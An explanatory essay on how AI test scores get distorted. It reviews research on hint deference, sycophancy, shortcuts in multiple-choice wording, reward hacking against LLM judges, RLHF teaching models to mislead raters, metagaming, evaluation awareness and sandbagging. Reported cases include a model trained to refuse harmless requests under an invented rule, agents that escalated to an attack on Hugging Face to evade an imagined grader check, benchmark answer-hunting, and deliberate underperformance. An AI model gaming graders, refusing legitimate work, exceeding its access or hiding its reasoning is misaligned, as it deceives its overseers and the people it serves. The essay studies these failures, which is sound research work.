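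Deferring to an expert may be sensible. In some versions, the prompt said how often the source was right. Gemma switched its answer on 1.3% of questions when that figure was 20%, and on 58.6% when it was 90%. Since Gemma got only 59% right without help, trusting a source that is right 90% of the time seems reasonable. Qwen switched about equally often whatever the figure was, which is harder to justify. But deference undermines the test equally whether or not it is sensible, because the score then partly reflects what the source knew.

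Strong models that explain their answers can be just as easy to lead. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, gave GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 questions in the style of US medical licensing exams. Without hints, the models scored between 86% and 92%. Adding a line that named the correct option raised all three to 99% or 100%, a small gain because they had little room to improve. When the line named a wrong option, they chose it 74% to 85% of the time. GPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned wrong hints about half the time, so a tester who read the explanations would often have missed the hint's influence. However, the hint stated without qualification that the option was correct, so a model might reasonably have taken it as coming from the examiner.

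A suggestion's effect also depends on the stated expertise of its source. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) attributed suggestions to people at four levels of expertise. A small DeepSeek model that scored 54% on medical questions gained 38 points when a board-certified physician endorsed the right answer and lost 36 when the physician endorsed a wrong one. A first-year student's endorsement of a wrong answer lowered its score by only 2 points.

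Some results in that study don't fit the pattern. On algebra questions, one Qwen model gained 18.9 points when a high-school student endorsed the right answer and 18.5 when the student endorsed a wrong one. The suggestion can't explain both gains, so adding a line of any kind must have changed how the model responded. The study didn't include a version with an irrelevant sentence, which would have shown this directly.

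Researchers often describe these results as *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to go along with the user. In *TrussTutor-Bench*, Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models for it, including some of the newest, with engineering problems about the forces in a framework of bars. A simulated student presented a correct solution, insisted that it was wrong and asked where the mistake was. The student also said that friends, the professor and the textbook all had a different result. On problems that each model had solved itself, Gemini 4 Argon rejected the correct solution in 1.6% of cases and GLM-5.3-Flash in 50.0%.

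Skill at the task did not guarantee resistance to pressure from the student. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 95.5% of the problems but confirmed the student's correct work only 78% of the time. The student never asked neutrally about correct work, so some of the rejections may come from a general habit of finding fault. Still, the best scores show that a current model can resist this kind of pressure almost completely.

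Sycophancy also covers behaviour that doesn't involve taking an answer from the user. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) asked 102 models for advice on personal decisions and found that every one gave more reasons for the user's initial leaning than against it. The user had no correct answer to give away, so this is closer to pleasing a grader. Hint experiments can also mix answer cues with preference cues. In *Lie to Me* (2026), one hint gives a Stanford professor's opinion and another is presented as coming from a stolen answer key, which are both answer cues. A third gives the letter that the automatic grader supposedly expects, which is a preference cue. All the hints point to the same wrong option so researchers can compare their effects fairly.

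### Clues in the wording of the test

Sometimes a question's wording makes the answer easier to guess, even when nobody suggests one. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, trained simple statistical programs to predict the right answers in 19 multiple-choice benchmarks from surface features, mostly which words and pairs of words appeared. These programs can't reason about law or physical space, so they could succeed only through clues in the text.

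The researchers measured success with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for guessing:

κ = (share right − share expected by chance) ÷ (1 − share expected by chance)

A program that gets 80% of two-option questions right has a kappa of (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. One that only guesses has a kappa of about zero. Kappa was above 0.2 on nine of the 19 benchmarks, and above 0.6 on two of those, which covered corporate lobbying and spatial reasoning.

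It is much less clear whether language models use these clues. Models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer did somewhat better on the questions that the simple programs had predicted correctly. But Pacchiardi and colleagues call their evidence inconclusive, and those questions may be easier. The simple programs also learned from each benchmark's own questions and answers. A language model would have had to learn the same patterns somewhere, perhaps from similar questions in its training data.

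A more direct test hides the question and shows only the options. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) found that all 12 models they tested this way beat chance. GPT-5 scored 56% on ARC, a school science benchmark where guessing would give about 25%.

One ARC question asked which item best demonstrates a reaction that gives off heat: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because it was the only item that didn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle.

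Many of the models' other methods for answering from the options alone required real knowledge. They recalled facts, ruled out options that were false on their own and guessed the missing question. On ARC, the guessed question matched the original 83% of the time when the model went on to choose correctly, compared with 9% when it chose wrongly. A student who could do that would know a fair amount of science. A high score from the options alone is therefore a reason to inspect a benchmark, but it does not prove that the benchmark is broken.

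*BenchMarker* (2026), a tool for detecting such shortcuts, supports this caution. Models did much better on questions they could also answer from the options alone, but this may be mostly because those questions are easier. They did slightly worse on questions that the tool flagged as having a shortcut.

Clues of this kind resemble the Clever Hans case less closely than a suggested answer does, because nobody reacts to the model while it works. As with other shortcuts in data, a blind examiner would not help. Test designers have to rewrite the options so that none stands out, or change the scoring. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025) discusses deducting marks for wrong answers and letting the model abstain, which reduces what it can gain by guessing.

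### A follow-up from someone who can't know the answer

Prompting a model until its answer is right involves a live questioner, so a blind test can prevent it. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model improves when asked to reconsider. A program without the answer key puts each question to the model and then, whatever the reply, sends the same message: "Please check your answer and give a final one." A second program, which takes no part in the conversation, scores the final answer even if the first was better. The tester fixes the number of follow-ups beforehand, because stopping when an answer looks right would let knowledge of the correct answer influence the conversation.

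The experiments by Stav and colleagues roughly followed this pattern. On a set of hard multiple-choice reasoning problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 first got 35% right. After it reconsidered every answer, it had corrected wrong answers on 12.75% of the problems but changed right answers to wrong ones on 13.25%, so its score fell to 34.5%. A tester who knew the answers and sent the same prompts only after mistakes would have kept the corrections, avoided the losses and reported 47.75%.

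The message should also be neutral. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), six models judged whether statements were truthful or deceptive, and false pressure to change their answers lowered accuracy by 6.3 points on average. When models changed their answers, they went from right to wrong about three times as often as from wrong to right. Even a polite request to check may suggest a mistake, since people tend to ask for a second look when they have doubts.

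Blind follow-ups make the test less like ordinary use, where an informed colleague would point out the faulty step. A model that is good at using such advice gets no chance to show it. Testing an animal alone has a similar drawback. The tester can run the test with both blind and informed follow-ups and report the difference, but this takes many more prompts.

A person or strong model writing prompts without the answer key may still work out the answer, so a fixed message is safer than a free conversation. Blind follow-ups also don't correct for an opinion in the original question, options that give the answer away, memorised answers or a grader's tastes. A tester who runs the whole procedure several times and publishes only the best conversation is again choosing the answers.

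## Do AI models learn what their graders like?

When a test has no answer key, the score depends on a grader's judgement. A model can then do well either by giving better answers or by giving the kind its grader tends to favour. Blind follow-ups don't help here, because the grader's taste affects the score even if nobody talks to the model during the test.

### How training finds a grader's weak spots

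Suppose a model writes eight answers to one question during training and a grader scores them. The training algorithm compares each score with the average of the eight and makes the features of the above-average answers more likely. If the grader likes long answers, the longer ones will score above average slightly more often than their quality warrants, and the model's answers will gradually get longer. If the grader likes a confident tone or neat lists, the model will gradually use those more too, whether or not they make its answers better.

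People can't grade every answer a model writes in training, so developers usually collect a limited number of human ratings and train a *reward model* to predict them. The reward model then does the grading, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that a reward model does much the same job as the automatic metrics that researchers use to test finished models. Both score outputs, and both can give a high score to an output that has features usually found in good answers but isn't good itself. If a developer trains with one and tests with the other, both may make the same error, and the developer may take their agreement as evidence that the scores are right.

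A weak spot matters only if the model stumbles on it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied LLM judges that compare a model's answer to a maths problem with the correct one. Some of these judges accept replies that contain no answer at all, such as a single opening bracket or the words "Thought process:". The researchers trained a small model with such judges as its only source of reward, and tried to predict which of 14 empty patterns it would exploit first. Their prediction used a quantity they call exposure:

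exposure = answers per training step × share of answers showing the pattern × share of those the judge accepts

With 256 answers per step, a pattern that appears in 2% of answers and that the judge wrongly accepts 60% of the time earns about three undeserved rewards per step. The model came to exploit a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs, and the first one was always the pattern with the highest exposure. The pattern that the judge accepted most readily came first in only six of the 12. So which pattern the model exploits first depends on how often the model already produces it, as well as on how readily the judge accepts it. In several runs a second pattern, which the judge accepted more often than the first, spread later and sometimes took over.

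This happened only on hard problems, where an empty reply that fools the judge is often the only answer in its group of eight to earn a reward. Training compares each answer with the rest of its group, so it strongly reinforces an answer that is the only one rewarded. That answer's reward is about 2.5 standard deviations above the group's average, compared with only about 0.5 for each rewarded answer when six of the eight earn a reward.

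The researchers had to plant the empty patterns in the model because it had produced them on its own in only 19 of about 175,000 answers. In the runs without planting, it never came to exploit any. The experiment therefore shows how a model finds a weak spot, but little about how often this happens in ordinary training. Long or confident answers presumably need no planting, since every model already writes some.

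### When people approve more wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a model on approval makes people approve more of its wrong answers. In one task, the model read a story and a question with two possible answers, then chose one and argued for it. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a coding problem.

The researchers trained small models with stand-ins for human approval. For the questions, they used two reward models. One imitated people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests, because people who check code tend to write a few simple tests.

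Then real people judged answers from before and after the training, without knowing which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each question, and ten students of computing or electronics had ten minutes for each program. The table shows how often they approved the model's answers to problems it got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after | Change in approval of all answers |
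|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

The share of correct answers barely rose. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training than on the earlier ones and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not become lazier.

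After training, the models defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence. Their programs were harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full test set. The untrained model's program passed 58% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

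In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found problems in the code behind this result, which had looked like strong evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. The reward models for the question-answering task were not given the story, so they could judge only how plausible an argument sounded. The model being trained was given the story, but the code cut it off so early that, by GPT-4o's estimate, at least 86% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model ended up giving the same answer letter about 98% of the time. Because it could not learn to answer correctly, training could only make it more persuasive.

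They then fixed these problems for the general reward model and switched to a newer model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they made the missing information unavailable again but kept the other changes, the model learned very little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose.

This criticism is limited because Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the part with human evaluators. They also accept that training on people's approval creates an incentive to mislead those people. The programming result does have a milder version of the same fault, because the experiment's code cut short about a third of the problems. It also capped the length of the programs, which may have pushed the model towards dense, unreadable code.

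The critique changes the explanation for why evaluators approved more wrong answers, but not the finding that they did. The question-answering half of the experiment shows what a model learns when neither it nor its grader can tell right answers from wrong ones. This is a fair warning about tasks too hard for anyone to check, but weak evidence about training in which the grader has the relevant facts.

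### A reply that answers nothing

LLM judges can fail in ways that no person would. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested a "model" that gave the same reply to every request. On AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 requests with a reference model's and picks the better one each time. The constant reply won 76.9% of these comparisons, or 86.5% after the benchmark's correction for length. The corresponding win rates for the best verified real model at the time were 51.3% and 57.5%. On MT-Bench, another benchmark with an LLM judge, the constant reply scored 9.55 out of 10.

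Replies that only praised themselves or asked to win scored less than 1%, but the successful reply was carefully built to confuse the judge about what it was reading. The researchers refined it by querying GPT-4 many times, so they worked out how to influence the evaluator, and the fixed reply only applied what they had found. Test designers can still use such a reply as an easy control, much like a detection-dog trial with no target hidden. A reply that ignores the question should score close to zero, and if it scores higher, the benchmark is measuring something other than the task.

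### Taking length out of the score

In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) introduced the correction that helped the constant reply. They asked models to be as concise or as detailed as possible, and compared the results with ordinary answers.

| Model | Brief answers: win rate before → after correction | Ordinary answers: before → after | Detailed answers: before → after |
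|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% → 41.9% | 50.0% → 50.0% | 64.3% → 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% → 23.0% | 18.3% → 23.7% | 24.6% → 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% → 18.2% | 15.7% → 25.3% | 24.4% → 30.3% |

GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary answers scored exactly 50% because they were also the reference answers. Adding one instruction changed its win rate by 41 points, although the model was the same.

The correction estimates what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. For example, a model might win 50 of the 100 comparisons in which its answer is about as long as its rival's, and 70 of the 100 in which its answer is much longer. Its raw win rate is 60%, but the corrected figure is 50%, the rate at which it wins when the answers are about the same length.

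In practice answers differ in length by all sorts of amounts, so researchers use a regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each factor contributes to an outcome:

log-odds of winning = difference between the models + *b* × difference in length

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of wins divided by losses. In the example they are ln(50/50) = 0 at equal length and ln(70/30) ≈ 0.85 when the answer is much longer. The difference between the models is therefore 0, and *b* is 0.85 if "much longer" counts as one unit. To correct the score, the researchers drop the length term and convert the remaining log-odds into a win rate. Here the remaining log-odds are 0, so the corrected win rate is 50%. The actual method also accounts for the difficulty of each request and gives extra length less weight once the gap is already large.

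Chatbot Arena applies the same idea to human votes. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, LMSYS, August 2024) describes a version with extra terms for headers, bold text and lists. Length had by far the largest effect. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially.

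The method doesn't separate padding from useful detail. If the longer answers in the example won because they included a step that the rival left out, the correction takes away credit the model had earned. Li and colleagues note that showing its reasoning may make an answer both longer and better. Claude 2.1's corrected score still rose from 18.2% to 30.3% as its answers got longer. The regression doesn't show whether this is because the correction left some of the judge's bias in place or because the detailed answers were better.

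This kind of correction also adjusts only for features that someone has listed. Newer models on Chatbot Arena seemed more emotionally expressive, so Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added terms for emojis and for positive or negative tone. The constant reply exploited a weakness that no term covered. Because the reply was short, the length correction raised its score by almost ten points.

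Developers can also try to exploit the correction. They could make a model cut off its answers to requests it handles badly, and the regression would then attribute the losses to the answers' short length. Dubois and colleagues limited this by making the regression attribute poor results to the model first and to length only afterwards.

They report that the correction raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. This is encouraging but not decisive, because Chatbot Arena's voters also turned out to prefer longer responses. The models that lost the most places were openly available ones that had gone through RLHF. This is more telling, because we would expect it if their developers had trained them towards the judge's preferences, though it doesn't prove that they did.

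### Tailoring answers to one judge

A preference for length is fairly common among judges, but preferences also vary from judge to judge. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared 60 designs for LLM judges, which classified responses with an average accuracy of 96.5%. On ambiguous items, though, two designs that differed only in the underlying model disagreed 36.5% of the time. *JudgeProfile* (2026) estimated what individual judges reward and found that Gemma 4 31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, while the older Gemma 3 27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. A judge's explanations may not reveal its preferences. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), judges often changed their verdicts because of superficial information, such as where a text supposedly came from, without mentioning it.

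A model that trains against one judge could therefore learn preferences specific to that judge. To check, researchers have a second judge score the same answers during training. If the first judge's scores rise while the second's fall, the model is probably learning the first judge's preferences. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a constant bias in either judge can't produce this pattern, because it would shift that judge's scores by the same amount throughout. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a panel of judges instead of a single second judge. The panel gets the same questions and marking criteria as the first judge, so any gap between their scores must come from the judges.

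Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained small judges to imitate a larger one, gpt-oss-120b, and then trained other models to score well with the small judges. When the small judges gave scores without reasoning first, most of the models eventually earned the maximum from them, while those models' scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Using a bigger judge only delayed this, and giving the judge marking criteria for each request did not prevent it.

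When the small judges were trained on gpt-oss-120b's own reasoning and reasoned before scoring, scores from both judges now rose together, which the usual check would count as real improvement. But when the researchers read about 100 answers from one model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, they found that it had learned to refuse harmless requests, invent a rule that forbade them and praise its own refusal. It did this consistently, and gpt-oss-120b kept rewarding it even after the researchers rewrote the judge's instructions to target the trick.

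The trick also worked on a benchmark with a different judge and different requests. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, judged by GPT-4.1, the model scored 89.6%, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5 and 92.4% for o3. A person who had asked for a story and received a refusal would have seen the problem immediately. The model scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, and models trained from two other starting points didn't match its performance.

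So a second judge exposes tailoring only if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. gpt-oss-120b shared them, which is not very surprising because the small judges had copied its reasoning. GPT-4.1 shared them too, although it had no part in the training. Both are OpenAI models, however, and a judge from another developer might have been harder to fool. A person who reads even a few dozen answers is a better safeguard against this trick than a third LLM judge, but Wen's experiment suggests that people would miss subtler tricks.

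Another approach is to deliberately give the judge a known bias. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this and examines how a model in training comes to exploit the bias. The researchers then know what to look for, which they don't when studying biases the judge already has.

A model taught not to game its graders may still learn to do so with further training. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b to follow a set of rules, one of which was never to game an evaluation. They then trained it on coding tasks where gaming the tests was rewarded, and it learned to game them despite the rule. On written tasks unlike the coding ones, however, it still gamed the scoring less often than the original model, so the rules had some lasting effect.

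### Reasoning about the grader

None of these results requires a model to think about its grader, because training on scores alone can produce a habit of refusing and self-praise. But some models do think about graders. In March 2026, Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI published a study of metagaming, which means reasoning about scoring or oversight outside the given scenario. They followed OpenAI's o3 through a stage of reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, before any safety training.

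Schoen and Nitishinskaya used an automatic monitor to measure the share of attempts in which the model's chain of thought contained metagaming at different points in this training. For example, in a test of whether the model would falsify records to avoid a penalty, its chain of thought included speculation that a language model might score the answer for believability. In an impossible coding task, it included speculation about whether hidden tests would run after submission.

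The share rose both on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and on capability tests, which were hard engineering tasks. A narrower measure, which counted only statements that the model was in an alignment test, rose from 2% to 20.6% on the alignment tests and stayed at zero on the capability tests. The alignment tests were not part of the training, so the model had not learned to recognise them from practice.

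In the test about falsifying records, the share of attempts with metagaming climbed steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed roughly constant, so the rise probably wasn't caused by longer chains of thought mentioning more of everything. The incentives in the task mattered more. In one version of another test, the model learned that a high score on some questions would stop its developers from releasing it. Its reasoning about being tested became more common over training in that version, but not in one where a low score would stop the release.

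Over training, the model also used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" more often, and increasingly to mean something outside the scenario that was checking its work. People had to read a great deal of the model's reasoning to notice this, so a monitor that searched only for "grader" or "test" would have missed some of these references.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya write that metagaming "does not in itself cause harm". In one of the alignment tests, the model came to reason about oversight far more, but its rate of misbehaviour ended up about where it had started. A programmer who wonders what the hidden tests cover may write better code as a result. Schoen and Nitishinskaya study metagaming partly because a model would need this kind of reasoning to get around monitoring.

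Later training, including safety training, had mixed effects. Between the end of the capability training and o3's release, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of attempts in the test about falsifying records, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% in the impossible coding task, and it rose from 23.5% to 54.5% in the test where a high score could block release. Even the large fall is hard to interpret, because the model may have stopped reasoning about graders or may only have stopped writing that reasoning down. Finding out which happened may require looking inside the model.

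Metagaming is very rare in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT conversations. These figures count only reasoning that the model wrote out, the monitor flagged and a person confirmed, so the true rates could be higher. We can't compare the two figures with each other because they come from different models and use different units. We also can't compare them directly with the rates of 50% or more from the tests, because the tests often gave the model a specific reason to think about who was checking.

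### When the model is wrong about its grader

A model that reasons about its grader can be mistaken. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents took a cybersecurity test in which some tasks were accidentally impossible. The agents found a way to produce the required answers without doing the tasks. They did not expect this to be enough, because they had read the paper about the test and concluded that the grader would also check how they reached their answers.

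Hundreds of them then worked together on ways to satisfy or evade that check, and the effort grew into an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that, as far as its investigators understand, OpenAI had never put the check in place. The answers the agents already had would have passed. (METR is an organisation that evaluates AI models.)

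The agents' inference was reasonable given what they had read, but a researcher who considered only what the real grader rewarded could not have explained their behaviour. They did what they believed the grader would reward, which is why some tests for reward-seeking change a model's beliefs about its grader while keeping the task the same.

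## Do AI models notice that they are being tested, and does it change their scores?

A model can only react to a test if something reveals that it is being tested. Researchers need to answer three separate questions about any model: whether it can tell a test from ordinary use when asked, whether it considers this unprompted, and whether its answers change when it does. They have good evidence on the first, patchy evidence on the second and conflicting evidence on the third, so a high rate of recognition does not prove that a score is distorted.

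### Telling a test from ordinary use

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of whether models notice that they are being tested. They asked nine models which of 1,000 transcripts, drawn from 61 datasets, came from tests and which came from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.

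These scores are a measure called AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Imagine drawing one transcript at random from the tests and one from real use. The AUROC is the chance that the model rates the test as the more test-like of the two, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(test rated higher) + ½ × P(equal ratings)

Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. A model that scores 0.83 puts about 83 of every 100 such pairs in the right order, but it doesn't necessarily recognise 83% of tests, because that share depends on how suspicious it has to be before it says "test". The measure suits this purpose because asking about tests may make a model more suspicious of everything, and an even rise in suspicion changes neither the order of the transcripts nor the score.

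*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model did best. These scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier 0.83, because the transcripts were different and Li and colleagues picked the questions that worked best for each model. The trend within families is better evidence that the ability to recognise tests is growing.

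Some of that ability may come from a shortcut. In a side experiment, every model rated real conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as more natural than real conversations with other models. The identity of the model that wrote the replies explained about 11% of the variation in the ratings, when ideally it would explain none. If many of the real transcripts came from Claude, a model could do fairly well by recognising Claude's style, without noticing any signs of a test. Li and colleagues offer a partial correction, but the range of 0.76 to 0.89 doesn't include it.

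Whether a model appears to recognise a test also depends on what the researcher asks. GPT-5.4 read transcripts from two benchmarks of realistic coding and office tasks. It nearly always recognised that they came from a test when asked about their origin, but almost never said that the aim was to measure a model when asked about the motive behind the request. Both answers are defensible, since a benchmark can contain a practical job that somebody once needed done.

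Even a high AUROC wouldn't make a model's flags reliable in ordinary use, where tests are rare. Suppose a model flags 90% of tests and 20% of real conversations, and one conversation in a thousand is a test. It will flag about 220 real conversations for every test it flags. If it behaved better whenever it flagged a conversation as a test, it would also behave better in 20% of real conversations.

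### Noticing it unprompted

A model that can recognise tests when asked may not do so unprompted. Evaluators usually check for unprompted recognition by searching the model's reasoning and replies for remarks about being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, measured both prompted and unprompted recognition in three Claude models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the report it published with Claude Opus 4.6, gives the results.

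| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a test unprompted | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Picks out the test from a pair when asked (chance is 50%) | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Recognises a single test when asked | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Opus 4.6 was the best at recognising tests but mentioned them least often, so someone who had read only its transcripts would have concluded that evaluation awareness was falling.

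Apollo Research, by contrast, saw so many remarks about testing from early versions of the same model that it declined to give any formal assessment, because it thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. How often a model mentions being tested evidently depends on the test as well as the model. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), which used coding and game environments, found such remarks in several of its tests, but at an extremely low rate.

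A fall in the rate is therefore as hard to interpret as the fall in o3's written metagaming, which may have continued without being written down. Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, voiced awareness of an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5 (Callahan, 2026, *GPT-5.6 Can Game Its Safety Evaluations. The Government Cleared It Anyway*). Apollo cautioned that this was not clearly an improvement, and Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* also treats the drop as ambiguous.

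Callahan goes further and concludes that the model has learned to hide its awareness of being tested. The evidence is that GPT-5.6 Sol reasons about its grading more often than GPT-5.5 at similar effort, and METR (2026) observed substantial reasoning about the evaluation environment. This makes it less likely that the model has stopped reasoning about tests. But the researchers could read this reasoning, so it is poor evidence of concealment.

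Rates of evaluation awareness are not falling steadily across the industry either. Apollo Research's web page *Scheming research* reports that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate Apollo had seen up to May 2026.

### When recognition changes a task score

A model that recognises an arithmetic exam still has to do the arithmetic, so we might expect recognising a test to have little effect on skill scores. Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?* with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. They gave it the same tasks worded as an exam that asked for visible working and as a casual request for just the answer. The table shows how much the exam wording changed the share of correct results at two settings for how long the model reasons.

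| Task | Runs per wording | Change at medium reasoning | Change at high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 50 | +2 points | +12 points |
| Repairing code | 19 | 0 | +5 points |
| Arithmetic, with a warning that someone will review the reasoning | 24 | −4.2 points | +8.3 points |
| Arithmetic, with exam headings in Urdu | 24 | +8.3 points | −12.5 points |

Some scores rose and others fell, and most of the changes are small for the number of runs. With 24 runs, one answer changes the score by 4.2 points, so the largest drop is three answers. But the exam wording reliably lengthened the model's hidden reasoning, by around 300 characters on the ordinary arithmetic tasks and by more than 1,000 when the prompt mentioned a review.

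For code repairs at the high setting, the exam wording made the model 26 points more likely to use the required format, but no more likely to pass the check on the repair itself. A grader that checked only the format would have recorded a large improvement.

Ahmed and colleagues attribute these changes to evaluation awareness, but they never measured whether the model was aware of being tested. Asking a model to show its working can lengthen its reasoning without any such awareness. Their result is better evidence about the effect of exam-style prompts, which is still useful because many benchmarks use them. They also tested only one small model from 2025.

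A stronger model can gain more directly from recognizing a test, by finding its answers. BrowseComp is a benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that on two of them Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, identified the benchmark and obtained its answers. It tried the same approach on 16 other tasks and failed, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption*. The suspicion hurt its performance in four cases, where it searched for the benchmark instead of the answer and never gave a usable response.

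All this hardly changed the total score. Two questions out of 1,266 are worth 0.16 percentage points. After improving its checks, Anthropic flagged 11 answers that Opus 4.6 had reached by unintended routes when several copies of it worked together. Anthropic then blocked the leaks and reran those 11 problems. The model still got eight right, so the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

Anthropic did not class this as an alignment failure, because nobody had told the model to restrict its search. The cases matter more as a warning about benchmarks with many very hard or broken tasks, where this kind of behaviour could distort scores by far more than a quarter of a point. Opus 4.6 began looking for the benchmark after hundreds of failed searches, and OpenAI's agents in July 2026 began working around an imagined check after being given impossible tasks.

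Recognizing a test can also make a model's score too low. *Sandbagging* is deliberate underperformance, and it is most worrying in tests of dangerous abilities, where a high score could lead a developer to add safeguards or delay a release. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports that GPT-5 sometimes sandbagged to avoid losing capabilities that would help it pursue a long-term goal. Apollo Research also found evidence of sandbagging in a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Because these tests were designed to tempt models into sandbagging, they show that models can do it but not how often it lowers scores in ordinary assessments.

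Anthropic had another model read 1,000 transcripts from Opus 4.6's tests of dangerous abilities. People reviewed the suspicious ones and found no explicit sandbagging. Anthropic also looked for tasks on which later versions of the model did clearly worse than earlier ones, which could happen if the model had learned during training to hold back. It found eight among about 200. Refusals, near-perfect earlier scores and a quirk in short contexts accounted for six. The other two had no clear explanation, although a brief investigation suggested a harmless cause. Anthropic accepts that both checks could miss subtle sandbagging.

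To underperform deliberately, a model also has to identify which score matters. Callahan reports that in one of Apollo's sandbagging tests, GPT-5.6 Sol was entirely wrong about the test's purpose in roughly 70% of the samples where it reasoned about it. The strategies it chose in those cases did not serve its goal.

### When recognition changes conduct

Recognising a test can distort scores more on tests of conduct than on tests of skill, because a model that recognises a test of honesty can pass it by being honest only during the test.

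Personality questionnaires gave an early sign that models notice tests and answer differently. Salecha and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Display Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Big Five Personality Surveys*, varied how many questions a model saw at once. A batch of questions is easier to recognise as a personality test than a single question. As the number grew, the models' answers moved towards what people generally find desirable, such as being more outgoing and less anxious. GPT-4's answers shifted by 1.2 standard deviations of human scores, enough to move an average person above about 88% of the population.

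The effect persisted when the questions were reordered or rephrased. It shrank but remained when they were reversed so that agreeing gave the undesirable answer, so a habit of agreeing can't fully explain it. Asking more questions in a batch also changes other things, such as how easily a model can keep its answers consistent. The most likely explanation is still that the models recognized the test, but in either case the questionnaire partly measured how the model presents itself.

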